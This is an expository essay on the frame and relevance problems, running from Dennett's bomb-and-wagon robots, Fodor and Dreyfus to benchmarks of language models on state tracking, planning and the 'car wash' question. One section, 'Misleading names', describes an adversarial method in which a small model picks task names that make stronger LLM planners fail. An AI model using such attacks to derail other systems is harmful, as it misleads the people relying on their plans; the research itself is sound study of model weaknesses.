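Even a program with Cyc's millions of statements has to find the few that matter to the decision at hand, and find them in time. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett called this difficulty the frame problem and illustrated it with a story about a robot and a bomb. The story is probably the best-known example of the relevance problem.

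### Three robots outside a room

In Dennett's story, a robot named R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but hadn't worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb.

R1's failure illustrates the ramification problem, because the bomb's movement is an indirect effect of pulling the wagon. Unlike the program that ignored a missing rowlock, R1 had the facts it needed but didn't combine them.

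The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as the robot is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

R1D1 can already prove that the walls keep their colour, so its designers must have solved the narrow frame problem. It fails because the proofs take too long. A quicker way to handle non-effects wouldn't have saved it, because pulling the wagon, like any action, has any number of real effects that nobody cares about, such as the turning of the wheels.

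Finally, the designers teach a robot called R2D1 to distinguish relevant implications from irrelevant ones and ignore the latter. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, and the bomb explodes. R2D1 illustrates the relevance problem because it has to derive and examine each implication before it can ignore it, so ignoring an implication takes as long as considering it.

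Gryz explains why it is hard for the designers to write down in advance which facts are relevant to moving a wagon. If the battery were on the floor, it wouldn't matter to the rescue that the bomb was on the wagon. If the temperature outside the room were −100°C, cold enough to freeze the bomb, it would be safe to pull the wagon out, and a temperature the robot had never needed to consider would matter. The relevance of one fact depends on others, so a thorough robot has to examine combinations of facts.

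The number of combinations of facts grows quickly with the size of each combination. Suppose a robot has a million facts and can check a million items per second. It can check every fact in one second, but it needs nearly six days to check every pair and more than 5,000 years to check every group of three.

### Did the philosophers change the subject?

Some AI researchers thought this had little to do with their problem. Hayes wrote that the philosopher Jerry Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Drew McDermott titled his contribution "We've Been Framed: Or Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem". McCarthy was more welcoming. He began his notes on Dennett's essay, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), by remarking that it is always pleasant "to find philosophers in a helpful frame of mind".

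Hayes and McDermott had some reason to object to Dennett's use of the name "frame problem." Dennett readily admitted that he applied it to more than McCarthy and Hayes had meant, but he insisted that AI researchers had uncovered a deep problem about knowledge that generations of philosophers had missed.

They also had practical methods for cases like the wagon. Most programs follow what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy and, like STRIPS, keep every fact unchanged unless an action is listed as changing it. Such a program spends no time on the colour of the walls, so it avoids R1D1's failure. But if the designer has recorded only that pulling the wagon moves the wagon and the battery, the program's model will still have the bomb in the room, which is R1's mistake.

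A programmer could fix this by adding a rule that whatever is on a wagon moves with it, and by changing the goal from "the battery is out of the room" to "the battery is not near the bomb". A planner that works backward from this goal would check where the bomb ends up but would not check the walls.

So the puzzle in the story has an easy engineering solution, which works because the programmer knows that bombs are dangerous to batteries and has picked out the one side effect that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the remaining question as how the robot could ever determine that it had revised all the beliefs its action affected. The sleeping dog strategy doesn't answer this, because a robot can safely leave a fact alone only if its action hasn't changed that fact. Hayes and McDermott were right that the philosophers were discussing a different problem, but that doesn't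 make their problem any easier to solve.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor thought the relevance problem revealed a limit on what computation could explain about the mind. This was an awkward conclusion for him, because he was also a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations. His argument can be put in five steps:

1. Any belief may turn out to bear on any other. Scientists sometimes support a theory with evidence from an apparently unrelated field, and people find analogies between subjects that nobody had connected before.
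2. Whether one belief bears on another, and how strongly, depends on the rest of what the reasoner believes. The temperature matters to the robot only if it also believes that the bomb is on the wagon and that cold stops bombs.
3. Computation of the classical kind applies rules to the form of particular sentences. Given "A" and "if A then B", a program derives "B" by matching shapes, whatever else is in its memory.
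4. To take account of everything it believes, such a program must therefore either examine all its beliefs, which takes too long, or examine only a selection.
5. It can rely on a selection only if something has already determined which beliefs are relevant, which was the problem to begin with.

Fodor concluded that classical computation might explain specialised abilities that draw on limited information, but not how people decide what to believe in general. He compared the robot's predicament to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

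According to the encyclopedia, a computer that can quickly search everything it stores still needs a way to decide what to look up. A search engine can find every page, among billions, that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but it doesn't work out that the two are worth looking up together. Similarly, if the robot looks up "wagon" in an index of its beliefs, it will find that the bomb is on the wagon, but it has no obvious reason to look up "temperature".

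McDermott replied that people aren't fully reliable either. For example, novice chess players overlook consequences of their moves even though they know all the rules. A program that used quick and fallible rules of thumb to choose what to consider would be no more irrational than these players. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly objects that Fodor models reasoning on what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. Everyday common sense achieves much less, so a computational theory may have less to explain.

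Fodor answered that pointing to human limits doesn't explain where people draw the line on what to consider, or why they usually draw it sensibly. His answer seems right, but it weakens his conclusion. If a reasoner only has to be as reliable as a person, it doesn't have to survey everything it believes. Step 4 then shows only that nobody had explained how to choose well which beliefs to consider, not that computation can't do the job.

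### A refrigerator that changes the universe

Fodor also questioned the assumption behind the sleeping dog strategy, that most actions leave most things unchanged, by inventing a property. A particle is a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if Fodor's refrigerator is switched on at that time. When he switches it on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so a small action changes a fact about everything.

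This isn't a difficulty for logic, because a program can define the property in one sentence:

Fridgeon(x, s) ↔ Particle(x) ∧ FridgeOn(s)

When the refrigerator turns on, the program changes one stored fact, FridgeOn, and can work out whether a given particle is a fridgeon if someone asks.

Fodor's point was about what justifies the choice of properties. "Most things stay the same" is true if we count colours and positions, but false if we also count fridgeons. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar puzzle about predicting the future. He called something "grue" if it is green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the same evidence seems to support two incompatible predictions about emeralds examined later.

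Gryz replies that the point can be made without strange properties. The location of an elementary particle is a natural property, and it changes more often than Fodor's refrigerator goes on and off. People ignore it because it is irrelevant to almost everything they do. If so, choosing the right properties is part of the problem of relevance. For most programs, the designer has already solved this part by deciding what the program's sentences can describe.

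### Letting many processes compete

R2D1 fails partly because a single process has to evaluate every implication, one after another. In 2005, Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, and Bernard Baars, a psychologist, proposed dividing the work, building on Baars's global workspace theory. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialist processes that run in parallel and compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to all of them.

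Suppose R1 had a specialist for explosives, another for wheels, another for wall colours and so on. When R1 considers pulling out the wagon, the workspace broadcasts that plan. The colour specialist does not respond, but the explosives specialist responds strongly because the bomb is on the wagon. The workspace then broadcasts that the bomb will come out too, which may prompt the temperature specialist to report that it is −100°C outside. R1 connects the wagon to the temperature in two steps, without examining every pair of facts.

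Thielscher suggested a similar parallel architecture for the qualification problem. Both proposals address the time it takes to consider everything. But each specialist still has to respond strongly when its information matters and weakly when it doesn't. If the specialist for wheels responds too strongly, the robot will spend its time processing information about wheels. Using specialists replaces one large judgement of relevance with many small ones, which somebody has to program or the system has to learn.

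### Do skilled people ever face the problem?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, thought the whole problem came from a mistaken picture of intelligence. Crease (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, retells his example of betting on a horse. A programmer can list the obvious factors, such as the horse's age, its past wins and the jockey's record, but the horse may also have an allergy, or the jockey may be in a bad mood. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, suggested giving the program a "frame", a set of facts and rules for a familiar kind of situation. Dreyfus replied that the program would then need another frame to recognise when the first one applied, and so on without end.

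Dreyfus thought that an expert responds to a race from long familiarity with similar situations, without working through the factors as a novice does. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he held that people are already involved in a familiar world and analyse it only when something goes wrong. According to Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, Dreyfus traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that intelligent behaviour depends on internal representations. Dreyfus wrote that a Heideggerian approach "shows why it doesn't occur". Gryz compares this with Ptolemy's astronomy, which couldn't account for the phases of Venus. That puzzle disappeared once astronomers put the sun at the centre.

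Dreyfus seems right that people don't usually deduce the side effects of what they do. They sometimes make R1's mistake, as when they drive off with a cup of coffee on the roof of the car, but hardly anyone gets stuck like R1D1. Still, people can solve a problem without noticing that they are solving it. For example, they don't notice how they judge distance from the slightly different images in their two eyes, but some mechanism does it, and anyone who wants to build a seeing machine needs a mechanism of that kind.

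Dreyfus accepted that examples of his approach were hard to find. Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of reasoning over a stored description, but Dreyfus objected that they responded only to fixed features and not to changes in context. He preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of the brain, in which past experience shapes the patterns that brain activity settles into, and these patterns sort situations by the response they call for. For unfamiliar cases, where a person has to step back and figure out what matters, Dreyfus said background familiarity with the world is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he didn't explain how.

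### Relevance as something a network learns

Dreyfus's preferred mechanism depended on learning from experience, and so do artificial neural networks. A network's knowledge is spread over numerical parameters rather than written as sentences that a program must search. Perhaps training can enable a network to pick out the relevant considerations without such a search, as an expert does.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, don't mention the frame problem, but they describe a mechanism that bears on it. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called a vector. A procedure called attention updates these vectors at every layer of the network. In simplified form, the update for token i is:

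new vector for i = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The v's carry information from the n tokens in the text, and the w's are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how relevant each token is to token i. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a network can give "class" a large weight when it updates "it". The network computes the weights from the text without a hand-written rule, using parameters that training adjusted to better predict the next token.

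This gives some reason to doubt Fodor's third step. After a few layers, the vector for "it" can depend on every word of the text, not just a few sentences that match a rule. The network still surveys the whole text, which requires up to a million weights for 1,000 tokens each time it applies the procedure. But computers can calculate these weights in parallel, so the survey is practical. The model's background knowledge influences the result through the parameters rather than the text, so the network doesn't have to retrieve it fact by fact.

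In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) defends a more ambitious version of this idea. He argues that rational thought doesn't require innate knowledge of particular subjects, and that networks can acquire such knowledge from experience if they have modules for general faculties such as attention, memory and imagination. These modules work on any subject, unlike Fodor's, which were specialised by subject and closed to outside information. He regards it as a discovery of computer science that networks need separate memory systems and control of attention, not just simple association, to make decisions efficiently and flexibly in difficult environments. He says current systems are at best "slivers of rational agents".

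The main objection is that a network learns what is *typically* relevant, which may not be what is relevant in a new case. If temperature almost never matters in texts about wagons, training does little to teach a network to connect the two, even though it needs that connection in the case of the frozen bomb. Some philosophers therefore argue that the frame problem arises for neural networks too.

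Millière and Buckner describe a general version of this objection, in which a sceptic grants that models do well on cases similar to their training examples but holds that they can't reliably go beyond them. As evidence, the sceptic points to small changes in a task that make performance collapse. For example, a 2023 study found that models could fail at variations on the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Current models may well get these right, but the errors fit the objection because the resemblance to a famous riddle influenced the answers more than the weights in the question did.

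There is also evidence that training can produce more than a store of typical cases. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer to trace the values of variables through small programs. It began with shallow shortcuts but eventually developed a general method that worked whatever the variables were. Results for language models trained on ordinary text are less clear. One study found a general circuit for solving syllogisms (short logical arguments), but the model's knowledge of the world could override it when the two conflicted. People are similarly more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion.

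The dispute therefore depends on how well networks combine things they learned separately. A model may have learned from one set of texts that extreme cold can disable a device and from another that things on a wagon move with it. If it can apply both facts to a bomb on a wagon, it doesn't need an example that combines them. Buckner warns against judging such tests by an inflated idea of human ability. Few people would think of the temperature, so a network that overlooked it would not necessarily be worse than a person at judging relevance.

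### Putting the problem to 13 language models

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), independent researcher Shoko Oka tried to test directly whether language models can decide what is relevant. Her prompt asked the model to act as a city guide and listed ten facts about the city, including that an apartment building could collapse at any moment, a car had broken down on the street, children were playing in a square, and mimosa was flowering in a park. The model had to say which facts affected a visitor's route to the library and which it could ignore, and then suggest a route. The prompt also said that there was construction on the way, that the path by the café was closed, and that the visitor wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards.

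Oka ran the prompt five times on each of 13 models, counting a compressed version of one model separately. ChatGPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10 on six criteria, including the selection of relevant information, logical consistency and adaptability, for a maximum of 60 points.

| Model | Average score, out of 60 | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 52–56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 47.0 | 43–49 |
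| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40–49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 38–44 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 | 28–28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 20–33 |
| Phi 3, compressed | 19.0 | 19–19 |
| Six other small models | 0 to 10 | 0–13 |

Oka concluded that some commercial models may be acquiring the abilities the problem requires. The scores show that these models could write a sensible answer, while several very small ones could not. But the scores are weak evidence that the models can decide what is relevant, mainly because Oka had already reduced the world to ten facts. A model could consider all ten in turn, as R1D1 would have done, and still have time to answer. Oka also told the model in the prompt that some facts could be ignored, which R1 had to discover for itself.

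The scoring has problems too. ChatGPT-4o rated the answers and was also one of the models tested, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own, although Oka replaced the models' names with numbers. The prompt didn't include a map or say where the library was, so there was no correct route to compare the answers with. The two versions of Phi 3 differed by nine points, and Oka suggests that the rater may have been reacting to small differences in wording or tone. She acknowledges that using a single model as the rater is a limitation and recommends using human experts.

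Using Dennett's story instead would have created another problem, because it is probably in the models' training data. The story has been in print since 1984 and is widely quoted. Gryz reproduces much of it, and stevereads' blog post *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010) quotes R1D1's failure at length. A model that warns about the bomb on the wagon may be repeating the story. This is less of a problem for Oka's prompt, but advice about avoiding roadworks and closed paths is also common in text, so a model could answer well by repeating what usually matters to someone walking across a city.

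As with the potato on the passenger seat, changing one fact and asking again would be more informative. If the visitor has a severe pollen allergy, the flowers in the park become a reason to take another route. In Dennett's story, the battery could be on the wagon and the bomb on the floor, in which case the robot should pull out the wagon.

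## Language models on blocks and crates: tracking change in a closed world

Dennett's first robot had all the facts it needed but didn't work out where the bomb would end up. Researchers have given language models thousands of smaller problems of this kind, involving blocks, crates and trucks. The worlds are closed because the prompt lists every object, action and precondition.

A language model can answer many of these questions without frame axioms. Suppose the prompt states that crate 0 is on pallet 6 and truck 2 is at depot 1, and then that truck 2 drives to depot 0. If the question is about the crate, the model can use attention to retrieve the original statement about it, which nothing later in the prompt overrides.

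This resembles STRIPS, where a fact stays on the list until an action deletes it. But in the text, the sentence that puts truck 2 at depot 1 remains after the truck moves, so the model has to give priority to the later sentence about its location. The model also has to detect when a new sentence overrides an old one without mentioning it. If a hoist drops another crate on crate 0, "crate 0 is clear" becomes false, even though the new sentence doesn't contain the word "clear".

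### How far one pass can reach

A model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a chain of changes it can follow before it writes anything. It can locate a truck without following a chain, by finding the last drive that mentions it. But suppose eight people each hold one item and keep trading, and the question is who ends up with the frisbee. If Carol has it and trades with Alice, the next trade that matters is Alice's rather than Carol's. Identifying each relevant trade requires knowing who got the frisbee in the one before.

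If each layer followed one trade, a network with 60 layers could follow 60 trades. It is quicker to combine the effects of each pair of neighbouring trades, then of each pair of pairs, and so on. Sixteen trades then take four rounds, and 1,000 take about ten. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the sequence, while the number of layers is fixed.

Complexity theory makes the limit more precise. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by certain circuits of fixed depth. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five or more items is as hard as any problem in another class, NC¹. Most theorists expect that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can track trade sequences of every length in one pass.

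Writing down intermediate steps lifts this limit. Once the model has written "Alice now has the frisbee", that sentence is part of the input to the next pass, so each pass only has to follow one more trade. But the theory doesn't explain every failure. Nineteen trades need only five rounds of pairing, so a model that fails on 19 actions probably can represent a good method but hasn't learned one.

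### A test with eight people and eight items

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) generated questions from formal descriptions of 13 domains, so that a program could prove the correct answers. In a typical question from the trading domain, eight people each have one object. Zoe has a guitar, Dave has ice skates and Heidi has a necklace. The model has to say whether Zoe can trade her guitar for Dave's ice skates. She can, because each of them has the object they would trade. She could not trade it for "the necklace of Vic", because Heidi has the necklace.

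Other questions ask what is true after an action. The benchmark uses the same rule as STRIPS to compute the new state:

new state = (old state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

There are 8 × 8 = 64 possible facts of the form "this person has this item". After Zoe and Dave trade, they divide as follows:

- 6 facts were true and still are, such as Carol having the frisbee.
- 2 facts were true and no longer are.
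- 2 facts have become true.
- 54 facts were false and still are, such as Vic having the necklace.

Kokel and colleagues drew true-or-false questions from each of these groups, so about half of the questions are about what the action leaves unchanged. Those questions directly test the narrow frame problem. Other tasks include checking whether a sequence of actions is a valid plan. This was the hardest task for GPT-4o, which averaged 78 percent on the multiple-choice questions but scored only 53 percent on plan checking. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, averaged 87 percent and scored 63 percent on plan checking.

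TRAC and ActionReasoningBench are similar tests. TRAC uses only blocks and sequences of at most five actions. ActionReasoningBench has several domains and sequences of up to 19 actions. One of its questions can combine many claims about the final state, and the answer is "true" only if every claim is true.

### Updating the state one action at a time

Wu and Liu designed ProRAC to make a language model write down the intermediate states. The model first extracts the initial state, the list of actions and the question from the text. It then receives one action at a time, together with the current state and a handwritten description of the domain. For each action, it checks the preconditions and writes out the new state of every object. Finally, it checks the question against the last state. The language model does every step without a logic program.

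Wu and Liu tested ProRAC with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. All three models scored 100 percent on TRAC with it, though the two larger ones had usually scored above 90 percent without it. The longer sequences in ActionReasoningBench left more room for improvement. The table compares ProRAC with a single prompt containing two worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and shows accuracy on questions about the overall state after a series of actions.

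| Domain | GPT-4o, single prompt | GPT-4o, ProRAC | DeepSeek-V3, single prompt | DeepSeek-V3, ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 79% | 95% | 58% | 82% |
| Driverlog | 92% | 83% | 64% | 88% |
| Mystery | 69% | 86% | 76% | 100% |
| Grippers | 83% | 90% | 83% | 100% |
| Satellite | 75% | 84% | 67% | 78% |
| Spanner | 72% | 94% | 67% | 71% |
| Visitall | 87% | 53% | 53% | 69% |

ProRAC helped DeepSeek-V3 in all seven domains and GPT-4o in five. The percentages suggest that Visitall had only about 15 of these questions, so GPT-4o's large drop there amounts to about five answers. Wu and Liu think the cause was Visitall's initial state, which lists every connection between locations. ProRAC makes the model write out the whole state after each action, so a longer description probably also gives it more chances to make copying errors.

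Errors also accumulate, because each new state depends on the last. If a model updates the state correctly 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through 19 actions without an error is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83 percent. At 95 percent per action, the chance falls to 38 percent. This may be why GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three models, sometimes did worse with ProRAC than with a plain question.

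Wu and Liu sorted the mistakes they saw by the classical problem each resembled:

- **Frame problem:** the model changed the state of an object that the action didn't affect, or failed to update one that it did.
- **Ramification problem:** the model updated the object that moved but missed an indirect effect, such as the block underneath becoming clear.
- **Qualification problem:** the model failed to recognise that an action's preconditions held, or added preconditions of its own. GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to adding them.

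The labels fit these errors only loosely. McCarthy and Hayes had trouble because their premises didn't imply that the caller still had a telephone, whereas these models had the information they needed but used it incorrectly. The frame problem is about what an action leaves unchanged, so failing to update an object that the action directly changes isn't a frame error.

Some of the models' apparent mistakes were errors in the test. In one item from ActionReasoningBench, the second action has a hoist drop a crate it isn't holding, yet the answer key lists the whole sequence as possible. Wu and Liu found such errors while inspecting their results, corrected them, and ran experiments on the revised benchmark, but they couldn't check every item. They also point out that all three benchmarks use artificial "toy" domains. Their argument that a model that fails in these is even less likely to succeed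 in the real world is reasonable, but success in a toy domain doesn't imply success outside it.

### McCarthy's river puzzle, with a solver

Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, tested models on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle and 16 of the variations McCarthy wrote to test elaboration tolerance. In their method, a language model translates the English puzzle into an action language, a formal language for stating what actions do and when they are possible. A separate program then searches for a plan, and the model revises its rules in response to the output.

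On their own, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Ultra solved none of the 17 problems, ChatGPT-4 solved three, and o1-preview solved seven. LLM+AL, which used o1-preview to write the rules, also solved seven without human help. A person could repair LLM+AL's other ten attempts with an average of about three corrections each, whereas 50 rounds of corrections didn't help ChatGPT-4.

One of the faulty rules resembles the preconditions that GPT-4o-mini invented. In a variation where only one missionary and one cannibal can row, the model added a rule that the two rowers may not be in the boat together, which nothing in the puzzle implies.

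Ishay and Lee also let ChatGPT-4 write Python programs to search for plans. In several cases, it reused a program for the standard puzzle. This gave a correct plan when the missionaries and cannibals could exchange hats, which doesn't affect the crossing, but a wrong one when there was an oar on each bank. So the correct plan for the hats is not evidence that the program accounted for the change. One would expect this pattern if learning had hidden the qualification problem.

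The answer key seems to contain a mistake of its own. It lists the variation with a boat for three and five people of each kind as unsolvable, as McCarthy had originally claimed. But if the wording adds no further restriction, eleven crossings are enough. In Amarel's notation, where the digits give the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank:

551 → 520 → 531 → 510 → 521 → 220 → 331 → 030 → 041 → 010 → 021 → 000

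The cannibals never outnumber any missionaries on either bank or in the boat. Both o1-preview and LLM+AL got credit for finding no solution, so each should probably have scored six instead of seven. A solver doesn't prevent this kind of error, because it searches only the puzzle that the rules describe, and only for plans up to the length it tries.

### Frontier models catch up with planning programs

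All of these models are now old, and newer ones do far better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The tasks were much larger than those in earlier tests, with up to 477 blocks. Each model received a formal description of the actions and had one attempt to write a plan, without tools. An independent program checked whether the plan worked.

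They also gave the models a disguised version of every task, in which random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planner, but it prevents a language model from relying on what it has learned about trucks or blocks.

| System | Tasks solved with normal names, out of 360 | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
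| Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the planner with normal names and nearly as many with random ones. In its written reasoning, it often recognised four of the disguised domains from their structure, so memory of similar tasks may have helped it there. But it never identified the other four, and it solved only seven fewer tasks in those than with normal names, so memory of the domains can't explain most of its success.

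Longer reasoning seems to account for part of the improvement, as the theory of state tracking suggests. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied open models of up to 27 billion parameters on the ACPBench Hard questions. Larger model size and written reasoning both improved the models' judgments about which actions are possible and what they change. Neither helped much with deciding whether a state can ever be reached, which requires considering many sequences of actions instead of following one.

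*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) removed the answer options, so a model might have to identify the possible actions in a state by itself. With a few exceptions, the models tested scored below 65 percent. Huang and colleagues' newer results don't show how the largest 2026 models would do, because their study included none of those models.

A different test does include such models. Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *PetriBench*, used Petri nets, diagrams in which places hold tokens and each transition moves some of them. When transition t occurs, the number of tokens M(p) at place p becomes:

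M′(p) = M(p) − W(p, t) + W(t, p)

Here W(p, t) is the number of tokens the transition removes from p, and W(t, p) is the number it adds. Both are zero for every place the transition doesn't touch, so one formula covers all the non-effects. The models still made many mistakes on complicated nets. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96 percent on the easy questions and 78 percent on the hard ones. At its medium setting, it scored only 31 percent on the hard questions, where guessing would give about 25 percent.

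These scores reflect difficulty with search more than the frame problem. A typical question asks how many different states the net can reach within a given number of steps, so a model can correctly update every state it considers and still miss other reachable ones. As in the microworlds of early AI, the difficulty grows with the number of possibilities, even though the description is complete.

### Misleading names

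Random strings remove the help that familiar names provide, but badly chosen words can harm planning more. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to pick names that would make a stronger model's plans fail. They changed only the names, and a conventional solver confirmed that each task was still solvable.

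In one easy task, an agent has to pick up a key and open a locked door. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 83 percent of the time with the normal names, 73 percent with random English words and 14 percent with the adversarial names. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 93 percent to 16 percent. Checking the plan and letting the model try again helped, but DeepSeek-R1 reached only 27 percent.

Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the adversarial names meant in another simple task. It recovered most of the meanings and planned well once it used its own translations. The model could evidently infer the task's structure, but it often failed to do so while also trying to plan. Both models date from 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss with random strings suggests that newer models depend less on names. But random strings are a milder test than adversarial names because they don't suggest a wrong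 meaning.

Models also struggle with unfamiliar constraints. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) reports that adding constraints to large block-stacking tasks cut the performance of otherwise strong DeepSeek models by more than half. The prompt states the constraints, so the models are again failing to use information they have.

### What a valid plan demonstrates

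Frontier language models now appear able to carry facts forward in a closed world, since they have written valid plans of more than 200 steps. If errors at each step were independent, a model would need about 99.65 percent accuracy per step to have an even chance of completing such a plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro often made the block tasks easier by putting every block on the table before building anything, which leaves a simple state to track. But a plan of this length still requires the model to keep most facts fixed while it changes a few.

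Learning therefore comes close to what STRIPS achieved on the narrow frame problem with a built-in rule. Nobody gave the models frame axioms or trained them on these particular tasks. However, Corrêa and colleagues note that the models need large clusters of specialised chips, while conventional planners typically solve the tasks in their study within seconds on one processor core.

The same results provide almost no evidence about the qualification problem. In Corrêa and colleagues' example action, a truck drives from one city to a connected city, and its location changes. No truck in that world has a flat tyre or an empty tank. The program that checks the plans uses the same description of the actions as the prompt, so a plan can't fail for a reason the prompt leaves out.

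## The car wash question: unstated conditions in language models

In the planning tests, the prompt listed every condition that mattered, but a question that spread online in February 2026 left out a crucial one. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. The question doesn't state that the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned, and several chat assistants recommended walking because the distance was so short.

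*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post in which Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The post dates from 15 February, but a Taiwanese news report from two days earlier, *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026), describes a similar ChatGPT screenshot already circulating on X. When a Taiwanese influencer tried the question, ChatGPT again recommended walking, while Gemini recommended driving and asked whether the user planned to wash the car by telekinesis.

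The car's presence at the car wash is a hidden constraint, a precondition that a request leaves unstated but that decides the right answer. It is easy to express in logic. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) does so with axioms that come to this, in simplified notation:

Washes(x, car) → CarWash(x)

Washes(x, y) → SameLocation(x, y)

A program that works backward from the goal needs something that washes the car. By the first axiom this must be a car wash, and by the second the car must be at the car wash. The car is with its owner, so any successful plan has to move it. The proof does not use the distance. The program finds the constraint easily because someone gave it the right axioms, whereas a language model has to bring up the condition by itself.

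### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a larger test by Opper, which sells software for working with language models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 42 of the 53 chose to walk. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Only five chose to drive every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 chose to drive seven times out of ten, and 33 models never did.

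Some of the right answers came with reasons that had nothing to do with the car's location. On the first run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. On the next ten runs, it made the same argument about food but recommended walking each time.

Opper also had a survey company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent said to drive. Only seven of the models did better than that. Respondents just had to choose between two buttons and had little reason to think hard, so the survey probably understates how many would drive if the dirty car were their own. Some may also have thought the car was already at the car wash, since the question doesn't say where it is and someone who asks whether to walk or drive usually has a real choice. One answer from Claude Opus 4.5, to walk there and then drive the car through, fits this reading.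 But most of the wrong answers gave saving fuel and helping the environment as reasons to walk a short distance, which doesn't suggest that they relied on any assumption about the car.

Opper has a commercial interest in the result, because it uses the article to recommend its own tools for making models more reliable. But the test was simple, and other researchers have also found that most models recommend walking.

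The original question is much less useful as a test now that it is famous. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky explains that people can no longer reproduce the mistake because "it's been learned." In a later rerun by Opper, one answer's reasons for taking the car included the claim that top models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test. Testing whether a model takes account of the car now requires changing the question.

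### How far a model would walk

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, began by changing the distance. They used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so they could read off the exact probability of each answer. For a distance d, they computed:

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The score is positive when the model prefers walking and negative when it prefers driving. They calculated it for 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For the car wash, distance shouldn't matter, so a model that treated the car's presence as a precondition would have a negative score at every distance.

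None of the models had a flat curve of this kind. In every one, the score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the score for coffee, but from a lower starting point:

s(d) for the car wash ≈ s(d) for coffee + δ

The shift, δ, ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. The table gives the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred to drive.

| Model | Drives to the coffee shop from | Drives to the car wash from |
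|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | never, up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m |

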